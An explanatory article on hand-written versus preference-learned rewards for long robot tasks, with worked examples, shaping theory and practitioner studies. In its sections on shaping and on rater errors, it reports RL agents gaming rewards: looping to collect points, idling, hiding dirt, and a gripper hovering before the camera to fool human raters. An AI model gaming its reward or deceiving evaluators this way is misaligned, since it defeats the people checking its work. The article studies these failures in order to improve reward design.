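# Rewards learned from non-expert preferences compared with hand-written rewards in long-horizon tasks

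## What a reward function does and why long tasks make it hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, the reward, and training changes the program so that it collects more reward in future. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. An engineer can write it as code. Alternatively, people can watch pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair, and a second program can learn the reward function from these preferences. The choice between the two approaches matters most on long tasks, where a program trained with a poor reward function often learns nothing.

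### Agent, policy, reward and return

A robot setting a table for one person might have four subtasks: put down the plate, lay the fork on its left, lay the knife on its right, and stand a glass above the knife. The program that controls the robot is the agent. Perhaps ten times a second, the agent receives a description of the situation (camera images and joint angles) and sends a command to the motors. Each such exchange is a step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. An episode is one full attempt, from the bare table until the setting is finished or time runs out, and a trajectory is the record of the situations and actions in that episode.

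A reward function gives the agent a number at each step. Training aims at a large return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, so a step that earns nothing (opening the cupboard) can still be worth taking. Most methods discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. Discounting favours early success and keeps the sum finite on tasks with no natural end. It also shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it arrives in 100 steps and about 0.00004 if it arrives in 1,000. At ten commands a second, the table-setting robot completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A task's horizon is the number of steps or subtasks from start to end, so this task has a horizon of four subtasks, or roughly a thousand steps.

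A reward function also ranks behaviours its author never thought about. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0, and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. With these numbers, driving beats parking until the risk of a crash passes one in six, which an engineer could easily fail to notice when choosing them.

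### Why a single reward at the end fails

The easiest reward to write for the table is a sparse one, which gives 1 when all four items are in place and 0 at every other step. It is hard to get wrong because it contains only the goal, but agents have trouble learning from it.

Suppose that, early in training, the robot has a 30% chance of completing each subtask it starts and must finish one before starting the next. It completes all four in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81% of attempts, or about one in 123, and the rest have a return of zero. An attempt that ends with three items in place and a toppled glass has the same return as one in which the arm never reaches the plate.

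Progress is also very hard to detect. If practice lifts the success rate on the plate from 30% to 40%, the rate for the whole task rises from 0.81% to 1.08%, or from about eight successes in a thousand attempts to eleven. Chance alone produces differences of that size. Even 30% is a high rate for a beginner. At 5% per subtask, the robot sets the table once in 160,000 attempts. The success rate also falls exponentially as subtasks are added. With eight subtasks at 30% each, the robot sets a table for two about once in 15,000 attempts.

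The rare success is also hard to learn from. The robot receives a single reward of 1 after roughly a thousand commands, only some of which helped place the glass. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called credit assignment, and a sparse reward leaves all of it to the learning algorithm.

Roboticists report the same difficulty. According to *ARM* (2026), a paper on reward models for robot manipulation, success-or-failure rewards are easy to specify but often prevent training from converging on long tasks. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as worst in tasks that combine different kinds of subtasks, such as setting a table. The same task can also take more steps, for instance when the robot sends commands at a higher rate. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026)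 imitates this by extending the horizon of standard simulated tasks tenfold. At that length, training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, converged much more slowly than training with occasional guidance from a pretrained robot model. This comparison measures how much guidance helps on a long task, and only indirectly how much the added length slows training.

### Dense rewards and shaping

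A dense reward gives informative values at most steps. For the table, it might give a small reward whenever the gripper gets closer to the plate, a larger one for a firm grasp, and a still larger one for each item in its place. Engineers call adding these intermediate rewards "shaping". Even the crudest version, one point per finished subtask, rewards many attempts that don't complete the whole task. Out of a thousand attempts at the 30% rate, 300 earn at least one point, 90 at least two, 27 at least three and 8 all four. The agent can therefore get good at placing plates long before it regularly gets as far as the glass.

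When the reward also guides the agent towards the goal, the return no longer measures exactly what the engineer wanted. If the agent earns a point every time it puts the fork down to the left of the plate, a very good policy is to lift the fork and put it down again until time runs out. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists this balance between stating the goal and guiding the agent towards it among four reasons why rewards are hard to write. Another is that an agent can produce the right sensor readings without doing the job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt its camera would otherwise detect. Some outcomes ought to carry an infinite penalty (the survey's example is the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment), but that breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to make up a finite one.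 And where goals compete, such as working fast and not breaking glasses, the designer has to quantify a trade-off that nobody may ever have stated.

Long tasks make a reward function harder to write because they have more steps to score. A typical hand-written reward is a weighted sum of features. A table-setting reward with separate terms for reaching, grasping and placing each of four items has twelve weights, even without a term for breakages. By comparison, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set only eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The practitioners were given the features, along with 15 pairs of clips marked to show which clip in each pair a separate domain expert preferred.

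Five of them saw only the returns that their weights gave to each clip. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the domain expert. They still made 44 adjustments on average, but their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. These averages are shaky because the groups are tiny. Reward designers ordinarily wait for an agent to train between adjustments, which nobody in the study had to do, so the real process is slower.

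*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, describes a choice between a reward that matches the designer's intention but is too sparse to learn from and one that is easy to learn from but may bias the agent towards a different goal. Finding a point in between takes trial and error, even for experts. Language models now do some of this work. Systems such as Eureka generate reward code, train a policy on it, and revise the code based on the result. According to the same study, such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. This makes older comparisons harder to rely on, because their "hand-written" reward was whatever one engineer had managed to produce.

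### Learning the reward from comparisons

Because every reward function implies a ranking, one can also be inferred from people's preferences. People compare clips, and a program searches for a reward function that gives the clips they preferred higher total rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula usually relates these totals to people's choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on the learned reward function, called a reward model, just as it would on a hand-written one.

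An early version came from swarm robotics, where the target behaviour belongs to the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag therefore asked a human expert only to rank policies. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program updates its estimate of the return to fit the ranking, and the robot uses that estimate to find the next policy to demonstrate. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal area after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that showed its candidate policies directly to the expert, without a learned estimate to filter out poor ones. However, the "expert" in the maze was a fixed rule that preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or arrived sooner.

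*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) then chose each demonstration to make the expert's answer as useful as possible. It was tested on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient, with a program again supplying the preferences. About 15 rankings were enough to match a method that started from an expert's own demonstration.

Both methods required judging whole trajectories, which becomes tedious when trajectories are long. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), instead used trajectory snippets that began from the same situation and were typically ten steps long. For a simulated bicycle they used 300 steps, only a few seconds of riding. Their expert was also a program, which compared each snippet with what a hand-designed target policy would have done. Real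 people make mistakes and get bored, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), addressed the resulting noise in the preferences.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) kept the short clips but no longer required both to begin from the same situation. They also replaced earlier methods' linear formulas over hand-coded features with a neural network, and used real people to judge the clips. Together, these choices were enough to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. The work was partly motivated by the need to save human time, since such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score. With a reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

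### Who is a non-expert

The early papers call the person who answers the questions an expert, and Christiano and colleagues call theirs a non-expert, but the terms are not opposites. Akrour and colleagues' expert is knowledgeable but can only judge and rank behaviour, not design a reward or demonstrate the task. In the applied projects that Muslimani and colleagues describe, the domain expert knows the task but typically lacks training in reinforcement learning, and the practitioner has to turn the expert's wishes into a reward function. Christiano and colleagues' contractors read a one- or two-sentence description before comparing clips, and may have known little about either the task or reinforcement learning.

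A non-expert is a person with no training in reinforcement learning or reward design, who may still know the task very well. A head waiter, for example, is a non-expert about the table-setting robot. Someone who has never seen a formal place setting lacks knowledge of the task itself, and comparing clips does not teach it. If that person prefers the clip with the fork on the right, the reward model will learn to reward putting forks on the right.

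Skill in reward design does not replace this knowledge either. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies for whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on simulated care tasks, such as scratching a patient's itch. One policy that scored well on the scratching task pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A nurse might think to ask about the force, but it is hard to see in a video, so they would need other information to judge it.

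### Three meanings of "faster"

Claims that learned rewards make learning faster use the word in three ways, and they can point in opposite directions.

Fewer environment steps means the agent needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Most learning curves show this. A step takes a little computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it takes real time and causes wear, so the same reduction in steps can be trivial or decisive.

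Fewer human hours means that people spend less time answering questions. The early papers counted answers, which is a poor measure of that time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but human time rose by less than a factor of ten because each clip lasted only one or two seconds. Their contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task.

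Researchers seldom measure engineering time, meaning how much work the reward's designer has to do. One exception is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which timed people as they designed rewards for five small grid worlds, either one world at a time or all five together. The 44 to 50 adjustments in the Lunar Lander study are another rough measure.

A reward model might save the engineer a week and still need more environment steps than a good written reward, because the learned reward keeps changing as new comparisons come in. In their benchmark tests, Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, without access to it, rather than to save steps. Where a paper does report a saving in steps, the size depends heavily on the written reward used for comparison. Almost any informative signal will look fast compared with a reward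 that gives a single point for a finished table. A reward with twelve well-tuned weights is much harder to beat, but it also takes someone time to tune.

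## Writing the reward by hand

A careful engineer starts with the task measure, the number used to judge the robot's final performance. For the table-setting robot, it could be the share of attempts that finish with all four items in place and nothing broken. A reward that copies this measure is usually too sparse to learn from, so the engineer adds intermediate terms, each with a weight, then trains an agent, watches what it does, changes a term or a weight, and trains again. The engineer keeps the task measure the same throughout, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a revision helped.

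In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Each trial requires a training run. If the agent misbehaves, the engineer also has to guess whether the cause is the reward, the algorithm, or too little training.

### A small reward with a loophole

Suppose the engineer writes this reward for the table:

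- 10 points when all four items are in place, which ends the episode
- 0.1 points at every step for each item in its place
- −5 points for each item that falls over

Rewarding the robot at every step for each item on the table removes the incentive to lift the fork and put it down again, because the robot now loses 0.1 points for every step the fork is off the table. But the best policy is now to place the plate, fork and knife and then stop, because the robot receives 0.3 points at every step while doing nothing. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps left, waiting is worth about 29.8 points. Setting down the glass earns only 10.4 points, ends the episode, and might knock the glass over.

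Raising the completion bonus to 50 fixes this, but only at that discount factor. On a long task, the engineer may well want a higher γ to give distant rewards more weight. With γ = 0.999, waiting out the same 500 steps is worth about 118 points, and the robot stops at three items again.

### Potential-based shaping

Some bonuses can't create a loophole of this kind. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. The engineer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary task reward plus

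F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the table, let the potential be the number of items in place, and let γ = 0.99. Placing the knife raises the potential from 2 to 3 and earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Removing it earns 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02.

Over a whole episode, nearly all of these bonuses cancel. One step adds γΦ(s′). The next step starts from s′ and so subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting shrinks to γΦ(s′). Only the two ends of the episode are left:

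F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first situation, s_T is the last, and T is the number of steps. The potential has to be zero when the episode ends, including when time runs out, so the total is −Φ(s₀). Every attempt starts from the same bare table, so no policy can change this total. The bonuses therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank.

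The table shows the difference for a robot with three items in place, comparing its return from that moment on if it sets down the glass at once with its return if it waits for the remaining 500 steps.

| Reward | Set down the glass | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for completion only | 10 | 0 |
| Completion, plus 0.1 per item per step | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Completion, plus potential-based bonuses | 7 | −3 |

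With potential-based bonuses, finishing beats waiting by 10 points, exactly as it does with no bonuses at all.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a smaller example. A bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If the engineer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle does best by never arriving. If the 3 points come from a potential, the bicycle also loses 3 extra points for the backward move, and the pair totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. The looping happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

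Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

Potentials suit tasks made of ordered subtasks. An experiment in Klassen's slides uses a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, losing a point per step. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula estimates the points the agent has yet to lose by treating the five stages as equally long and assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. To write it, an engineer needs only the order of the subtasks and a guess at the length of the task.

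However, a safe bonus isn't necessarily useful, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It cites earlier work by Laud and DeJong, who explained that shaping speeds up learning when it makes the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, small.

Potentials can fail to do this on long tasks because of discounting. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the potential is positive, small improvements earn a negative bonus. Suppose the table's potential climbed evenly from 0 to 4 over 1,000 steps, or 0.004 per step. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is about 0.004 − 0.01Φ(s), which turns negative once the potential passes 0.4, so every step in the last nine-tenths of a perfect attempt would bring a small penalty.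 An agent that starts out by valuing untried actions at zero would then prefer almost any untried action to the one that had just made progress. The best policy is still the same, but early in training the bonus steers the agent away from it.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential to correct this, although the constant can distort the reward for reaching a final situation. On a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko tested the best possible potential, the true value of every square. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. The initial estimates matter because adding the potential to them produces the same updates as giving the bonuses, as Wiewiora had already proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

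On a simulated or real robot with many joints, potential-based shaping may mostly save engineering time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot. But they were much less sensitive to their weights, so an engineer could tune them less carefully.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

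Even a reward that describes the task correctly may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent moves, eats or drinks at each of 200 steps, and success is measured by the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

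The researchers took nine possible values for each number, discarded combinations that were obviously wrong, and tested the remaining 5,196 rewards. For each reward they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task measure during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings would be similar if rewards that worked well under one setting also worked well under the other. The rankings for different discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings for two learning rates, which control how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, had a correlation of 0.11.

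Training a neural network for every reward would have taken too long, so the researchers tested other algorithms on 107 rewards that practitioners had written, all correct in at least the easy layouts of the grid. They trained agents with Q-learning and three deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The six pairwise correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a total of 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN, but 107 steps under A2C.

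Random differences between training runs account for part of this, since they also lower a correlation. But the researchers reran the most extreme cases, up to 1,000 times each for the Q-learning settings, and the differences remained. PPO and A2C were the only pair of algorithms that shared a best reward, which was the task measure without shaping.

If an engineer tuned a hand-written reward for one algorithm and an experiment compares it with a learned reward under a different algorithm, the hand-written reward may perform worse for reasons unrelated to how well it describes the task.

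### What thirty practitioners wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. "Expert" here means someone who had used or studied reinforcement learning. Of the 30, 17 were PhD students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and talked through their decisions as they worked. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

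The 30 participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each. Their final rewards led to the right policy in 25 cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards (53%) failed to encode the task, which fits on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

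Twenty-two participants in the study tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (another 68%) had discarded a reward that beat their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. This result is weaker than it looks, because the required margin was only four steps without hunger per 200-step episode and the researchers replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings for the test. Some of the gaps were much larger, though. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

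Judging by the participants' comments, many of the invalid rewards came from rating how good each situation was in itself, as most participants (83%) did. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, then gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. This is a sensible ranking of situations, but an agent given these numbers as its reward stands at the water and drinks forever.

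A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the water and the food are nine steps apart. On a trip to the food, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 from eating until thirst returns, then loses 9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. The total is about 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps.

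The agent maximises its total reward over the task, so the time it spends in each situation matters as much as the reward assigned to that situation. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this. The per-item reward for the table has the same flaw. Having three items in place is better than having two, but the robot shouldn't get more reward by staying at three. Longer tasks make the mistake worse because they give the agent more steps in which to collect the wrong reward.

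Booth and colleagues studied only this one small world, and their results could understate or overstate the errors people make in practice. A reward with four numbers leaves less room for error than a table-setting reward with twelve weights, but a practitioner with a week and a real project would catch some mistakes that participants had no time to catch during an hour in the laboratory.

### Whether non-experts can write a reward

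*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways for non-experts to instruct a robot. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". A reward is a table of scores, each for taking a given action while a given fact is true.

In the main study, 15 people recruited online watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour. Each task involved six or seven facts and four or five actions, with no randomness. A program then computed the best behaviour under each reward and compared it with the video.

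Of the 45 goals and 45 rewards that people wrote, 8 goals and 21 rewards were correct, though 4 of those 21 rewards also allowed other behaviour that scored just as well. People often got a goal wrong by including a condition that was true only in the middle of the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase. Including this step in a reward does less harm, because the robot can score for picking up the suitcase and then move on.

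The claim that non-experts specify rewards about as well as goals comes from two follow-up studies with 20 people in total. In the first, new videos highlighted the facts that stopped being true, and five people wrote 11 correct goals and 10 correct rewards out of 15 each. In the second, which used only the suitcase task and simpler scores, 15 people wrote 10 correct goals and 10 correct rewards. In the main study, writing a reward took 1.8 times as long as writing a goal, and 87% of participants found goals easier to write.

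A separate group of 15 people had to read a goal or a reward and pick the matching video out of three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Recognising what a reward will produce seems much easier than writing one, at least when the wrong answers are shown alongside the right one.

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayalew, Wang and colleagues studied 409 people, 34% of whom had some programming experience. Each person used one of four block-based interfaces to program a simulated household robot for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to someone in an unknown room or moving all the toys out of the kitchen.

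| Interface | What the user specifies | Correct programs | Average blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Instructions in order | 72% | 6.2 |
| Trigger-action | If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | Goals with a priority | 60% | 2.8 |
| Full | Goals, relevant situations and allowed actions | 51% | 8.7 |

The goals-only interface did worse than step-by-step instructions, and the difference between it and if-then rules could be due to chance. It beat if-then rules at finding a toy that could be in any room, a task where the rules had to cover every possible starting point. The researchers expected people to struggle with numbers, so instead of numerical rewards they asked for high, medium or low priority and converted the answers into rewards of 5, 3 and 1.

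The errors resemble those in Rani and colleagues' study. Among people whose goals-only programs failed, 34% had listed every step of the job as a goal instead of the final result. In the task that required priorities, many also failed to put their goals in a clear order.

None of these tasks was long in the way that makes learning hard. Ayalew and colleagues' robot already had skills such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the coffee", so a whole delivery took a handful of decisions. In both studies, a program with a complete model of the task computed the policy, typically in well under a second in Ayalew and colleagues' study. The participants therefore had to write a correct reward, but not one that a robot could learn from by trial and error. For the table, writing a correct reward amounted to listing the four items and their places. The studies suggest that many non-experts can do this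 with a good interface, but they don't test whether non-experts can write the dense terms and weights, which the trained practitioners got wrong.

### Checking a reward against an expert's rankings

Since people judge behaviour more easily than they write numbers, an engineer can use their judgements to check a written reward before training on it. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A domain expert ranks some examples of behaviour, and the engineer calculates the return that the written reward gives to each. If there are no ties, the score is

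(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means that the reward orders every pair as the expert does, and −1 means that it reverses every pair. In the earlier driving example, the reward ranks a one-in-ten risk of a crash above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The other two outcomes are a safe trip and a certain crash, so there are six pairs. The reward reverses one of them, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Adding potential-based bonuses doesn't change the score as long as the examples have the same starting conditions, because the bonuses don't change the order of the returns.

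Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between two written rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The "expert" ranking of 12 examples came directly from the task measure, so it was always right, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

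The running score in the Lunar Lander study was this same coefficient. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, including the 15 that the participants saw. The practitioners who saw the score reported a 30% lower workload and trained agents that landed on the pad more often.

The five practitioners without the score had an average landing rate of 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what would result if one person's reward worked every time and the other four people's rewards never worked. The score may have helped people avoid complete failure more than it helped them fine-tune their rewards. The engineer still has to choose the features, and the score can't reveal a fault that none of the ranked examples contains. If no clip shows a robot waiting beside three finished items, a reward that gives points for waiting can still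 score 1.

Muslimani and colleagues then had a program, instead of a practitioner, fit the eight weights to all 148 judgements. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 50% of trials with the standard method for learning from comparisons, and in 70% with a method that maximises a smooth version of the alignment score. With ten training runs per method, this difference could be chance. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's default reward, which its designers wrote by hand for the same eight features, landed on the pad in 100% of trials.

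## Collecting comparisons from non-experts

One researcher supplied all 148 judgements in the Lunar Lander study. Training a neural network to serve as the reward usually takes hundreds or thousands of judgements, often from people hired online for about an hour. Before collecting them, researchers have to decide how much of the robot's behaviour to show, what to ask about it, whom to ask, and which pairs of clips to include.

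### Frames, clips and whole trajectories

A single frame is the quickest to judge. It shows whether the fork is to the left of the plate, but not whether the gripper is approaching the glass or has just bumped into it. A whole trajectory shows both, but watching two 100-second attempts at setting the table takes more than three minutes. The person then gives one answer about 2,000 steps, and the learning algorithm has to infer which steps determined that answer.

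Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so short clips are a compromise. Very short clips saved little time because people still needed a moment to understand what they were seeing. For longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly linearly with clip length.

Suppose a person takes three seconds to get oriented and answer, plus the time to watch two clips side by side. In an hour, that person can judge 900 pairs of one-second clips or about 280 pairs of ten-second clips. The longer clips are worth showing only if each answer is more than three times as useful as an answer about the shorter ones.

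Short clips from long tasks are also hard to compare because they often show different subtasks. If the four subtasks at the table take equally long, two clips picked at random from complete attempts show the same subtask only a quarter of the time, and with eight subtasks only an eighth. The other pairs might show one robot laying a fork neatly and another setting down a glass clumsily. One person may prefer the neat work and another the robot that is closer to finishing, and the two answers imply different rewards. Researchers can avoid this by pairing clips from the same stage, but then the comparisons contain no evidence that a table with three items is better than a table with one.

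### What to ask

The answer to "which is better?" carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, and less if the answer was easy to predict.

People can also say that two clips are equally good, or that they can't tell. Forcing them to choose between nearly equal clips makes a trivial difference look like a real preference. Algorithms usually treat a tie as a signal to give both clips about the same total reward, and discard the pair if the person can't tell. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, tested both options with programs in place of people. On its hard task, making a four-legged robot walk, agents did better when the program could declare ties or skip poor pairs than when it always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

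A ranking of several clips carries more information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, found in simulation that ranking three options worked as well for learning the reward as choosing the best of five. This is roughly what one would expect, since three options have six possible orders and a choice from five has five possible answers. The person also has fewer clips to watch, although ranking them takes more thought.

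*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes several other feedback formats from Bıyık's research group. People can say how strongly they prefer one option, or whether they want more or less of some attribute, such as speed. They can also watch one trajectory and say in ordinary language what should change. The robot learned almost twice as fast in elapsed time from this language feedback as from comparisons, partly because people had only one trajectory to watch.

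### Whom to ask, and about which pairs

When Bıyık's group tuned the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton, only the wearer could say which gait felt better, so the method had to work with few answers. For tasks with a shared goal, researchers can hire many people, but not all of them will understand the task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught online participants a simple driving game and then tested them on it. In two of the experiments, they discarded data from 52 of the 109 participants because those people failed the test or made an obviously bad choice.

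The number of questions varies widely between tasks. *B-Pref* allowed 500 to 2,000 for its walking robots and 10,000 to 20,000 for its robot arms. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 20,000 answers would take 17 to 28 hours. Readers can easily overlook this human time when a program answers the questions instead.

Choosing the pairs well reduces the number of questions. A common method trains several reward models on the same answers and asks about pairs on which they disagree. *B-Pref* found that this worked better on the four-legged robot than picking pairs at random. Picking pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was slower and no better than random. The agent also has to do something worth comparing, so PEBBLE, one of the two methods in the benchmark, first trains the agent without any reward to reach as many different situations as it can.

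Finding good questions can take longer than answering them. In Palan and colleagues' study with a physical robot, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık reports that a later method needed a tenth as much data as earlier ones, and that generating questions in batches greatly shortened the wait. But the most informative pairs may also be the hardest to judge. In *B-Pref*, pairs on which reward models disagreed produced more ties than random pairs. A tired person who has to choose between two such clips may guess.

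### How answers go wrong

People sometimes press the wrong key or lose concentration. Researchers can find these random errors by showing the same person the same pair of clips twice and checking whether the answer changes. If answers change mainly when the clips are nearly equal, the person probably can't see the difference.

If half of the participants prefer a fast robot and the other half a careful one, their pooled answers look like guesses, even though each person's answers are consistent. Sorting the answers by person reveals the disagreement. A reward model trained on the pooled answers learns a compromise that may suit nobody. Bıyık's group instead fits several reward functions to such data.

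Errors caused by a misleading viewpoint are hard to detect because all the raters make the same one. Seen from directly above, a glass held just over the table looks like a glass standing on it. Asking more people produces the same wrong answer, and their agreement makes the data look reliable. Only a second camera or another measurement reveals the error. In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons, a simulated gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object, which looked like a successful grasp.

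People can also be wrong about what the agent can do. Someone who sees the robot holding a glass by its rim may assume that it can set the glass down safely, and so prefer that clip. If the robot always drops the glass from this position, the answer rewards a grip that leads to failure. These errors cluster in particular stages of the task, and the answers depend more on where a clip ends than on what happens in it.

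### How much false answers cost

Nobody can look up a real person's true reward function, so it is hard to know which human answers are false. *B-Pref* uses simulated teachers instead. Each one consults a known reward function and has a single flaw:

- A noisy teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula. It prefers a clip worth 5 points to one worth 4 only 73% of the time.
- A careless teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
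- A short-sighted teacher gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps count for more than half of the total.

The two methods in *B-Pref* often performed poorly with the noisy and careless teachers. Training the reward model as if every answer were only 95% certain barely helped. None of the teachers has a misleading viewpoint or a false belief about the robot, so good results on this benchmark don't show that a method can handle either.

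Even occasional random errors greatly reduce the information in an answer. By a standard formula from information theory, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits, about half as much as a reliable one. The figure drops to 0.28 bits at a 20% error rate, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%.

The effect of false answers on performance depends heavily on the task. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a 20% drop for PEBBLE when 10% of answers are wrong, in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*. In their own experiments, they randomly flipped a share of a simulated teacher's answers and compared PEBBLE's way of learning rewards with a more robust method. The table gives the change in the agent's score, relative to the same method with no false answers.

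| Task | Method | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | PEBBLE's | −29% | −64% | −70% |
| | Robust | −1% | −5% | −19% |
| Walking on two legs | PEBBLE's | −5% | −10% | −38% |
| | Robust | −4% | −3% | −9% |
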